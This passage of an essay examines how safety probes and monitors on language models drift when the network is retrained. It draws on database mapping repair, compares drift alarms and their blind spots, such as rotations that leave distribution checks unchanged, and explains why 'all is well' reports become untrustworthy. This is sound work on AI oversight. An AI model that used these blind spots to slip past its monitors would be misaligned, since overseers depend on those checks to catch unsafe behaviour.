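Changes in what human terms mean are harder to study with activations, because the network and its inputs can stay the same. Shire and Kim excluded successive releases of Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, from their main comparison because the list of hazards had changed as well as the network. A probe trained on the old list could work as before and still give wrong answers under the new one. To find such errors, people have to relabel old cases using the new meaning and see which labels change.

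### How databases repair a mapping

Database administrators face the same problem whenever someone splits a table or renames a column. In the early 2000s, Velegrakis, Miller and Popa developed *mapping adaptation*, which finds the rules that a schema change affects and rewrites them. It preserves the designer's earlier choices where possible, whereas generating a new mapping from scratch might lose them.

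The owner of an outside data source may change it without notice, so the Maveric system, which McCann and colleagues described in 2005, monitors live mappings. It learns what data from each source normally look like and raises an alarm when the data stop fitting that pattern. If a price column suddenly contains telephone numbers, the mapping has probably broken. Maveric may miss a swap between two columns with similar prices, because the data may still look normal.

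Another approach treats the change itself as a mapping. Suppose M takes schema A to schema B, and E takes A to its new version A′. Arenas and colleagues describe how to get from A′ to B by inverting E and then applying M. If B, the human side, changes instead, one applies M and then a mapping from the old terms to the new ones.

Duan's method for repairing probes has the same form, although the database theorems don't cover it. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new versions of a network and fits a matrix that maps the new activations to the old ones. The old probe is then applied to the mapped activations. In Duan's test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

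That standard doesn't cover thresholds. When Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair, it preserved the ranking, but with one fitting method the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the rate to within about 2% of its target in all nine cases they tested, without new labels, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before. If the labelled texts are still available, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) recommends training a new probe, which takes little compute.

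Repeated repairs of a database mapping can lead to rules that the original language cannot express. Suppose that Follows(x, y) means that the predictor follows a figure x to a place y, and the first mapping is

Follows(x, y) → Seen(x, y)

Follows(x, y) → ∃b Badge(x, b)

The museum then replaces its records with a list of which badges visited which places:

Seen(x, y) ∧ Badge(x, b) → Visited(b, y)

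Together, these rules require each figure to have one badge that visited every place where the predictor followed the figure. The rule Follows(x, y) → ∃b Visited(b, y) is too weak, because it allows a different badge for each place. A rule about two places at a time would force each pair of places to share a badge, but three places might still not share one. However long the rules in a finite list, a figure can visit more places than they cover. The exact requirement needs a function f that gives each figure its badge:

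∃f ∀x ∀y (Follows(x, y) → Visited(f(x), y))

This is a *second-order* rule, because it asserts that a function exists. Fagin and colleagues had shown that rules of this kind can express any composition of ordinary mappings. In *The language of plain SO-tgds*, Arenas, Pérez and colleagues prove that some of the resulting mappings have no inverse, even under the weakest definition of an inverse then in the literature. A chain of repairs could therefore produce a mapping that the next repair cannot invert. To avoid this, they restrict the language slightly, in a way that preserves the certain answers to conjunctive queries. Every mapping in the restricted language has a maximum recovery, which an algorithm can compute in polynomial time.

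### Four alarms and their blind spots

The most direct way to detect drift is to draw new scenes at random, find out what really happened in them, and compare that with the reporter's answers. If the reporter's error rate is p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So 300 correct answers in a row show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. Showing that it is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

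Such limits hold only for scenes like those sampled. Testing 300 short prompts would not have revealed that DeepMind's averaging probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts. Random samples can also miss rare events. If one scene in a thousand contains a theft, there is a 74% chance that 300 random scenes contain none, and the check then can't show whether the reporter detects thefts. Staging thefts helps, but only with tricks the engineers can think of.

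A mapping may have drifted if the reporter's answers break a constraint on the human concepts. For example, if the reporter places one diamond in both the vault and the lobby, something is wrong, and we can detect this without labels. But this check misses any drift that preserves the constraints. Suppose retraining swaps the activation directions for "vault" and "lobby". The reporter still places each object in exactly one room, but every answer about the two rooms is wrong. Constraints that treat the rooms differently can catch the swap. If deliveries can arrive only in the lobby, the swap shows as soon as the reporter places an arriving delivery in the vault.

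Engineers can run the same set of texts through each new version of the network and check whether the activation statistics have changed. Shire and Kim compared several checks of this kind across 156 combinations of model update and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if the rate of false alarms had at least doubled or at least halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
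|---|---|---|
| Has the AUC on stored labelled prompts dropped? | 1.9% | 100% |
| Do the average and spread of scores imply a changed false-alarm rate? | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Has the number of stored harmless prompts flagged changed? | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Has the distribution of scores changed at all? | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The last check finds the most damage but also flags nearly half of the undamaged cases. General measures of similarity between networks can instead miss damage. One standard measure of similarity between the base models of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer, yet the probe's false alarm rate roughly tripled.

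Comparing distributions can also miss a rotation. If the activations form a round cloud, rotating it about its centre leaves its average and spread unchanged, even though the activations for every text have moved. Comparing each text's activations before and after would reveal the rotation. Neither comparison can detect a change in what people mean by a word.

If two independently trained probes give conflicting answers, at least one is wrong. As with the unanimity principle, agreement is weaker evidence, because a rotation of the network's representations affects probes with similar weights in the same way, so they can still agree when both are wrong. It is better to compare the old probe with one trained on the updated network using the stored labels. Conflicts between these two point to a change in the network, but the comparison can't detect a change in what people mean by the concepts,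 because both probes use the old meanings.

*Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) studies the same problem for translations between programming languages and logics. AI models wrote all the paper's code and most of its text, and no human reviewed either for semantic correctness, but the proof checker Lean has verified the core theorems. One of them states that if two separately built chains of translation agree on a program, either both are faithful on that program or both contain the same error in the result. Three independently written translators did share an error: they failed to halt a program after it jumped to an address with no instruction. Running the original program directly and comparing the results exposed the error.

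### What to trust while a mapping is in doubt

When an alarm signals drift, people may still need answers before anyone can repair the mapping. Kirsch's calculus grades each translation by the evidence for its fidelity, and a chain of translations is only as reliable as the least reliable one in it, though some answers don't depend on these grades.

Suppose the question is whether a program can reach a state where x = 42. The system translates the program into a form that a solver can analyse. If the solver returns yes, it also returns a *witness*, in this case the inputs that lead to that state. The system translates these inputs back and runs the original program on them. If x reaches 42, the answer is right, even if the translators and the solver are faulty. Their errors could make the system miss a true answer, but a false yes would fail this test. Only the software that runs the program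 and checks the result has to be correct.

If the solver answers no, there is no input to run as a check. "No input leads to x = 42" covers all inputs, so it is guaranteed only if every translation in the chain was faithful for all of them and the solver was right.

Inspecting the vault can play a similar role to rerunning a program, though it isn't an exact counterpart. If the reporter outputs "a screen hangs in front of camera 3", a guard can go and look. If the screen is there, the report is correct whether or not the mapping has drifted. But the guard has nothing in particular to inspect if the reporter outputs "nobody has tampered with anything". While a mapping is in doubt, the owner can therefore use reports of trouble as leads to check, but should not rely on reports that all is well.

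A "there is" answer helps only if its witness leads to a reliable check. "Someone has tampered with something" has nulls for both the person and the object, so the guard doesn't know where to look. "There is a diamond on the pedestal" includes a place, but a good fake would pass a quick inspection, so the guard would need a test that only a real diamond passes. For the hardest questions in ELK, people may have no such test, and without one a witness can't replace a trustworthy mapping.

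Some "for all" answers can be trustworthy even when the translation is deliberately crude. Kirsch proves that if a simplified model allows everything the original program can do, and perhaps more, then any state the simplified model can't reach is also unreachable in the original. By analogy, a reporter could flag anything that might conceivably be tampering. If it then flagged nothing, the owner could conclude that there was no tampering, provided the reporter's criteria covered every real case. After drift, that condition is in doubt. The probe on Mistral's chat model lost half its detections in a single update, and a threshold loose enough to catch every case before such an update may miss some afterwards.

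Kirsch also says that old results remain valid after an update, without further checks, if the new version gives the same output as the old one wherever the old one worked and differs only by handling additional cases. Retraining a network usually changes its activations on almost every input, so it doesn't meet this condition. By this standard, the owner would have to validate the mapping again after each retraining before relying on another report that nothing is wrong.
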